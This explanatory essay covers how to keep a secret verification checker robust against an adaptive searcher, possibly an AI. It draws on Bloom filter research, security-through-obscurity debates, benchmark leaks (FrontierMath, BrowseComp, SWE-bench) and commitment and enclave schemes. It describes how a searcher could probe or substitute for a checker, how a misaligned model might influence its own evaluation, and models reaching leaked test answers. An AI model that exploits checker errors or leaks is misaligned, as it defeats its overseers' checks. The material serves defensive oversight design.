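Computer scientists have proved that a public algorithm with a small random secret can withstand an adversary who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. One of the clearest cases is the *Bloom filter*, a compact record of a list that always recognises items on the list but sometimes wrongly accepts others. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) describes the standard version as a row of bits and several hash functions, which turn each item into positions in the row. Adding an item switches on the bits at its positions. The filter accepts any item whose bits are all on, even if other items switched them on by coincidence.

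A Bloom filter's usual error rate applies only to items chosen without knowledge of the filter's random choices, and the same condition applies to δ. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, describe a spam filter that stores its list of trusted senders in a Bloom filter. A spammer can open email accounts, check which ones get through, and use the results to find many more addresses that the filter will wrongly trust.

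Naor and Yogev call a filter *resilient* to t queries if an adversary that has made t queries, choosing each in light of earlier answers, has at most an ε chance of then naming a new false acceptance. They show how to make any Bloom filter resilient against adversaries with realistic computing power. The filter first scrambles each item with a secret-key cipher, and everything except the key can be public. The key is the only extra memory the filter needs, and the error rate rises by a negligible amount. A filter for a million addresses with an error rate of one in a thousand needs at least about 10 million bits, so a 128-bit key adds very little to its size.

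If the adversary keeps going after a false acceptance, each new item still has about an ε chance of being falsely accepted, so the total risk over s items is at most about sε. The chance doesn't rise because scrambling removes any useful connection between items, so knowing that one address was falsely accepted doesn't help the adversary find others.

A world model can't scramble the plans it evaluates in this way, because it needs their details intact to predict their results. Making a bridge one centimetre longer should barely change the prediction, so a searcher that finds one mistake in the model can usually find others nearby. The Bloom filter result supports the general method of publishing the algorithm and hiding a random choice, but its error rate doesn't apply to a family of models.

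The result also depends on the cryptographic assumption that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Naor and Yogev prove that without them, an efficient adversary could defeat any Bloom filter that used substantially less memory than the full list. Their construction withstands t queries from an adversary with unlimited computing power by using extra memory in proportion to t. Similarly, Shannon found that a cipher with perfect secrecy must have at least as many possible keys as possible messages. A filter that stores the whole list needs no secret because it makes no mistakes for an adversary to find, and the same would be true of a perfect checker.

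*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020), by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, covers programs that keep a running estimate, such as the number of different visitors to a website, without storing all their data. Its methods keep every estimate within a chosen margin of the truth, with high probability, even if an adversary picks each new visitor after seeing all the earlier estimates. One method runs several copies of the program, each with its own secret random choices. It publishes one copy's estimate and leaves that number unchanged until the count has moved noticeably, then switches to a copy whose estimates nobody has seen.

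The number of copies needed depends on how often the published answer has to change. A count that climbs from one to a million grows by 10% only about 145 times, so roughly that many copies can cover a million visits. An operator with a supply of independent checkers could make them last in the same way, by retiring one only when its answer has revealed something new.

Secret randomness doesn't protect every algorithm. Naor and Yogev recount a 2013 result by Hardt and Woodruff about *linear sketches*, which summarise data as a small set of weighted sums. No linear sketch can keep accurately estimating the Euclidean norm (overall size) of its input when an adversary can adapt the inputs a moderately large number of times. Each kind of checker therefore needs its own argument that keeping its random draw secret is enough.

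### The case for hiding the model

Kerckhoffs had in mind a cipher that thousands of people would use for years, whereas a final check applies to one dangerous plan. The law professor Peter Swire's 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, explains why that difference might matter. It compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publishing the flaws in popular software helps the many people who have to fix them, while revealing the position of a minefield mostly helps the enemy.

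*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), which gives an earlier version of the model, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but not against someone who has seen it or heard about it from friends. Hiding a defence is most useful when the attack is the first, the attacker learns little from it, and attackers can't share what they learn. Firewalls, packaged software and ciphers fail all three conditions, since attackers can easily probe them thousands of times and post the results online. An attack on several control centres of a power grid comes closer to meeting the conditions, because the attackers can't rehearse it in full.

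A well-run final check also comes close to playing the part of a key. The searcher gets few submissions and learns only that a plan failed, and the operator counts teams that share results as one team. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* describes security as a game biased towards attackers, who can query the system while it can't query them. A final check reverses much of that advantage, because the operator receives the complete plan and can study it for weeks.

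Publishing a family of checkers can also make the attack easier. Suppose the bad plans that a search normally produces fool one of the 16 models on average, but the worst possible bad plan fools 12. If the models stay hidden and the searcher can't build good substitutes, a typical bad plan passes about 6% of the time. If the operator publishes them, the searcher can optimize against all 16 together and perhaps find the plan that passes 75% of the time. Publishing gives the operator a limit on the pass rate that holds even when the searcher knows all the models, but that limit may be much higher than the pass rate under secrecy.

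Sometimes the operator has no family of models to publish. CITP gives the example of a troopship crossing an ocean, where the navy has to hide the route because it can't encrypt the ship. The operator of a power grid is in a similar position if only one good model of the grid exists, and a hidden checker is better than none.

Secrecy also slows attackers and may expose them. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that people accustomed to military security would keep even a sound design secret, because attackers would then face a greater risk of detection. *Security Through Obscurity*, from CERIAS, a computer security centre at Purdue University, adds that attackers may have to probe a hidden system, which gives its defenders a warning. A series of strange submissions might likewise warn a checker's operator.

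### The case against relying on it

Swire's model depends on how much attackers learn. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) considers this hard to estimate and says a defender who underestimates it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often difficult. For a checker, the number of possible messages limits what the searcher can learn from rejections, but not what it can learn from public data, former employees or its own substitute models. The searcher may have practiced ten thousand times on a close copy of the checker before making what the operator sees as a first attempt.

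Secrecy also keeps out people who could find the checker's errors. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, write that open analysis of ciphers has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the designers missed. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, recalls that software companies used to deny their bugs and leave them unfixed until outsiders began publishing them. The operator of a hidden checker is tempted to do the same. Swire himself warned that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to keep more secret than is good for society.

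Kerckhoffs blamed the poor state of French ciphers partly on the lack of serious work on codebreaking. Experts were recommending systems that a fairly experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. One Sunday, a coded message arrived at the war ministry while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked an officer to try without it, and the officer deciphered the message within a few hours.

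In a comment on the CERIAS article, the security writer Simson Garfinkel observes that published code is safer only when people examine it and fix what they find. Perhaps few people would volunteer to audit 16 simulators of a regional power grid. In Swire's terms, disclosing a checker helps both the searcher to exploit its errors and the operator to repair them. This is a reason to show it only to chosen reviewers who have no part in the search, though they would be fewer and less independent than the public.

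An unnoticed leak does the most damage, because the operator keeps relying on a checker that no longer protects anyone. Kerckhoffs tells how Henri IV of France had the mathematician François Viète break the cipher that members of the Catholic League used in letters to the Spanish government. The king could then follow his enemies' plans for almost two years. CERIAS likewise warns that an attacker who finds a software flaw and keeps it secret can exploit it until it is fixed.

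Even a small chance of such a leak can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose that with probability r the searcher has secretly obtained the model and found a bad plan that passes it. The chance that its first bad plan passes then has the same form as for a system that may recognize its test:

r + (1 − r)δ.

If δ is 10⁻⁴ and r is 1%, this comes to about 1.01%, a hundred times the operator's figure. An operator who accepts a total risk of 1% would have allowed 100 submissions, but even the first submission exceeds that limit. Making the model more accurate hardly changes the result, because nearly all of the risk comes from r.

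A draw can leak too, but the operator can make a new one for every project with almost no effort. A stolen draw then exposes only one project, and the published δ still holds for the next, whereas a stolen model exposes every plan it judges until someone discovers the theft.

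## Keeping the checker secret in practice

Even if nobody steals the checker, a searcher can learn about it through ordinary work, often without anyone breaking a rule. The count of submissions doesn't reflect these leaks.

### Leaks without a query

If the checker's test cases or answers have appeared on the web, they are most likely to leak to an AI searcher through its training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls the removal of such material "not an exact science". The model scored 99.79% on a 2025 school mathematics competition, and Anthropic warns that leaked answers may have inflated the score.

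Publications can reveal how a checker works even if its contents stay private. A paper that describes a simulator's equations and data sources helps a searcher build a close substitute. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests that AI developers remove details of specific tests and oversight methods from the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam admits that the case rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument, with experiments still under way. The proposal also relies on developers to filter the data, and they may themselves want a passing result.

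**Staff and tools** are harder to separate than files. An engineer who moves from the checker's team to the searcher's still knows the checker's weak points. An AI system used to repair the checker can also read it. Under time pressure, Anthropic's engineers used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated the model and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this created a significant risk with that model, but warned that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it.

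**Stored answers** build up wherever people use a checker, in log files, backups, spreadsheets and emails. A folder of old plans with their verdicts may be enough to train a substitute, even if the checker itself stayed secure.

**Earlier accepted plans** show what the checker accepts. Suppose a regulator has published 200 approved bridge designs, and a new firm studies them. Copying a sound design does no harm, but if one of the 200 is unsound and passed because of an error in the checker, the firm can copy the flaw without knowing it. Even the firm's first submission isn't independent of the checker, because the firm has already seen 200 designs that passed.

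### FrontierMath and its held-out problems

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions. The exception was a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

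According to a statement from Epoch in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training models on the material. OpenAI may well have kept its word, but nobody outside the company could verify that.

The held-out problems made it possible to partly check whether access to solutions had raised the score. The hardest level, Tier 4, had 48 unpublished problems when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28, and Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, the model solved eight problems at least once, and five of them were held out. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. If access to the solutions had raised the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small effect, but the held-out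 set remained useful and made the score on the other problems easier to believe.

When Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro and two rival models in their developers' own web apps, it sent the problem statements, but not the solutions, to those companies' servers. Checking a plan avoids this exposure because the planner sends the plan to the checker, and the test cases stay with the checker.

The arrangement has changed little since then. Epoch still discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the collection.

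### BrowseComp and the leaked answers

BrowseComp, a test from OpenAI, measures how well an AI system can find obscure facts on the web. Its answers were supposed to stay hidden from the models that took it. But no one controlled every copy of the answers, and a model taking the test has to search the web, where copies might turn up.

In March 2026 Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's published scores after an improved detection system found answers that the model had reached in unintended ways and the original system had missed. Correcting three wrongly credited answers lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent version, Anthropic found 11 cases, blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the model solved 8. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went through the same correction, solved 5 of 11.

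The test as a whole kept most of its value, because a dozen bad answers barely change an average over more than 1,200 problems. A final check on a plan gives only one verdict, so averaging can't reduce the effect of a leaked answer. The corrections also show that an operator may need more than one attempt to find out how far a leak has spread.

### A test that expired on schedule

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. In that method, a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The paper was public, so keeping the method from the agents depended on the models' training data ending before the paper appeared and on cutting the agents off from the internet.

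GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved almost none. Before Epoch finished its write-up, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose newer training data probably included the paper. Both showed signs of knowing the method. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of it but did not fully match the paper. For those two models, the test no longer measured invention, although nobody had leaked anything.

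Astra's write-up did not mention the published method. Epoch could tell that Astra knew about it partly because it had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation. A custodian who sees only the finished plan would miss a clue like that, so it helps to require the searcher's working records too. Someone other than the person who reports the verdict can then check those records for signs of a leak.

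A test can stay useful longer if its answer isn't public yet. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on two unpublished papers. Its designers ran it with the papers' authors, who could keep the answers secret until they published.

Epoch AI has also built tests from problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer to leak. It retires a problem once someone solves it, according to *About FrontierMath*. In one set of open problems, 17 have since been solved, and Epoch AI compares the dates of the solutions with when each model's training data ended. As of late October 2026, the most recent training data of any model it had tested ended in June, before the first of those solutions.

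The programs that check proposed solutions still need protection, because a searcher could look for mistakes in them. Epoch AI sells access to these programs for *FrontierMath* and promises not to give any customer exclusive access. The fees help pay for new problems to replace those that have been solved.

### How a custodian can run the check

These cases suggest five arrangements, which work best together:

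1. **Appoint a separate custodian.** The custodian holds the only working copies of the checker and gains nothing from a pass. It shouldn't build search models, take its main funding from the searcher, or maintain the checker with the searcher's tools. The ARC Prize Foundation, which sets abstract puzzles for AI models, has a version of this arrangement. It publishes some puzzles for practice and reports models' scores on others that it keeps private.
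2. **Log every consultation.** The custodian records the frozen plan, the submitter, the time and the version of the checker before running anything, then adds the verdict. It also records everyone who opens the checker's files, for any reason.
3. **Return one bit.** The searcher learns only whether the plan passed, and the custodian releases every answer at a fixed hour.
4. **Set an expiry date.** The checker retires on that date even if it has submissions left.
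5. **Have a replacement ready.** Different people should build it, from different data if possible, before the old checker expires. Otherwise the people in charge will be tempted to extend the deadline.

The expiry date guards against leaks that nobody notices. If a checker has a 0.1% chance each month of leaking unnoticed, there is about a 1% chance that it has leaked after ten months, which alone uses up a total risk limit of 1%. No operator can measure that monthly chance precisely, so it is safer to guess high. If the searcher is an AI, the operator also has to retire the checker when a new model's training data extends past the date when the checker's contents, or anything that reveals them, became public.

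Public tests also become unreliable, but their users may be slow to notice. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in August 2024, and it became a standard measure for new models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reported that the tasks had leaked into training data and that some of the tests were faulty. OpenAI was able to recommend a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, the same day.

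### Proving that nobody changed the checker

Because the checker is secret, the custodian could swap it unnoticed after seeing a plan, to favour a friend or block a rival. A *cryptographic commitment* lets others detect the swap later without seeing the checker now.

It uses a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Anyone can compute a file's hash in moments, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the hash or to find two files with the same hash. The custodian proceeds as follows:

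1. Before the search begins, it puts everything that determines the verdict into one file, C. This includes the model, the pass mark and any random numbers that the model will use.
2. It generates a long random value, u, and computes h = H(u ‖ C), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end.
3. It publishes h with the date and keeps u and C secret.
4. After retiring the checker, it publishes u and C. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with h.

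If the custodian has changed even one digit of C, the hashes won't match. Anyone can also run the logged plans through C to check that the custodian reported the verdicts correctly.

The random value u prevents the searcher from guessing the model. Suppose the custodian drew one model from a published family of 16 and published only its hash. The searcher could hash all 16 files and see which one matched. If u is 256 bits long and is hashed with the model, the searcher would also have to guess u, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

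A commitment can also help show that the draw was fair. Suppose the custodian commits to a number from 1 to 16, and a public lottery announces another once the plan is frozen. The custodian adds the two numbers, subtracts 16 if the total is above 16, and uses the model with the resulting number. If the custodian chose 11 and the lottery announces 9, the total is 20, which gives model 4. The custodian couldn't steer the result, because it committed before the lottery. The searcher knows the 9 but not the 11, so all 16 models remain equally likely from its point of view.

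Hashes protect the log in a similar way. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, nobody can alter or delete an old entry without changing every hash that follows. The custodian can publish the latest hash once a week, which reveals nothing about the plans.

None of this shows that the checker is accurate or stayed secret. The custodian could publish ten commitments and later open whichever one suits it, so each project should have exactly one commitment. The custodian could also leave a consultation out of the log. A physical test has no file to rerun, but the custodian can still commit to the written procedure and the conditions it has drawn.

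### Running the check inside sealed hardware

The custodian normally sees every plan in full. That may be unacceptable if the plan is a trade secret or if the searcher is an AI model whose developer won't hand over a copy. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a way to test an AI model without the developer or the auditor seeing the other's material.

They use a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. The enclave encrypts its memory, so even the owner of the machine shouldn't be able to read it. An audit works like this:

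1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a pair of encryption keys. The public key lets anyone encrypt a file for the enclave, and only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it.
2. The hardware signs a statement, called an *attestation*, of which software is running and which public key belongs to it.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send their files to the enclave.
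4. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the test on the model in a closed-off area, so that neither can tamper with the rest of the system.
5. It releases one overall result, together with a signed statement that links this result to the hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log.

Users can later confirm that the model answering them is the one that took the test. The same design could check a plan. The searcher would submit the plan, and the custodian would submit the checker. The enclave would confirm that the checker matched the published commitment before releasing a pass or fail.

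Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests on a small Llama model. They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
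| No enclave, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 processor cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore costs 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports the extra cost over a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the four cores without an enclave. The lower scores in the first three rows come mainly from compressing the model to fit in limited memory.

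For a final check, the delay would probably matter more than the money. A million-token check would cost $58 and take more than six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and about 83 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to perhaps five times with GPUs that support enclaves, though they did not build that version.

Everyone still has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon, because its key signs the attestations. Researchers have also found attacks on several kinds of enclave. An attestation identifies the software version, so the parties can refuse a version with a known flaw, but not one with a flaw that nobody has reported. They could run the same audit on hardware from several makers and decide later which results to believe. That would make a false result less likely but weaken secrecy, because breaking any one enclave would expose the model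 and the test.

An enclave also starts with an empty memory each time, so it can't count earlier submissions. The custodian needs to keep an outside log and prevent anyone from running the checker without adding an entry. A working system would need to prevent someone from reusing old messages, but Schnabl and colleagues leave out the details of how to do this. Even if the enclave runs the test correctly, the test itself may be bad.

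### Judging a checker that the public can't see

FrontierMath shows how long errors can remain in a secret test. Epoch AI announced the collection in November 2024. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more, together 42% of the original 350.

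Secrecy probably delayed the discovery, because few people could read the problems. But the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public and human engineers had checked them, and OpenAI still took 18 months to abandon the benchmark, which it did partly because some of the tests were faulty.

An outside reviewer can look for errors without the public seeing anything. Suppose the custodian has committed to each problem separately, with its own random value. The reviewer picks ten of the 350 at random, and the custodian opens only those, keeping the other 340 secret. If 42% of the problems are faulty, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. The sample would therefore almost certainly include a faulty problem, although recognising the fault in a research-level problem could take days.

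A simulator is harder to sample because its equations work together, so the reviewer would need the whole file. The reviewer would first compute the file's hash to confirm that it is the checker the custodian committed to, and could then run it on plans with known outcomes, examine the evidence for δ, and compare the log with the submission limit. The reviewer then publishes a judgment and the reasons for it, but not the file. Because reviewers could leak the checker, the log should name them, and they shouldn't work for the searcher until the checker is retired.

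The operator can publish much of the remaining information, including who built the checker, who paid for it, who has seen it, how many plans it has examined and how often it has needed correction. Epoch publishes the size of its collection, OpenAI's role, 12 sample problems, the instructions it gives models and a dated list of changes. Anthropic's corrections give the old score, the new score and a general reason. None of this reveals the answer to a problem still in use.

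Government evaluators face the same conflict. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, the software it uses to build its evaluations, so outsiders can examine how a test runs without seeing the questions. The institute's findings on a particular model often reach the public through the developer. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections on testing by the institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, and on work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Readers can see who tested the model, but the company being tested controls the document. A custodian that published its own verdicts would be easier to hold to account.

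Researchers can learn more from a retired checker than from any review of one still in use. Once a checker is public, they can reproduce its verdicts, search for bad plans it would have passed, and find out whether the claimed δ was realistic. But if the replacement has similar errors, the searcher can use the published checker to find bad plans that the new one will pass. The custodian should collect bad plans that the old checker passes and measure how many the new one also passes. If the share is high, the custodian should show the old checker only to reviewers until it has a less similar replacement. It should also mark the published files clearly, so that AI developers who follow Cam's suggestion can keep them out of training data.
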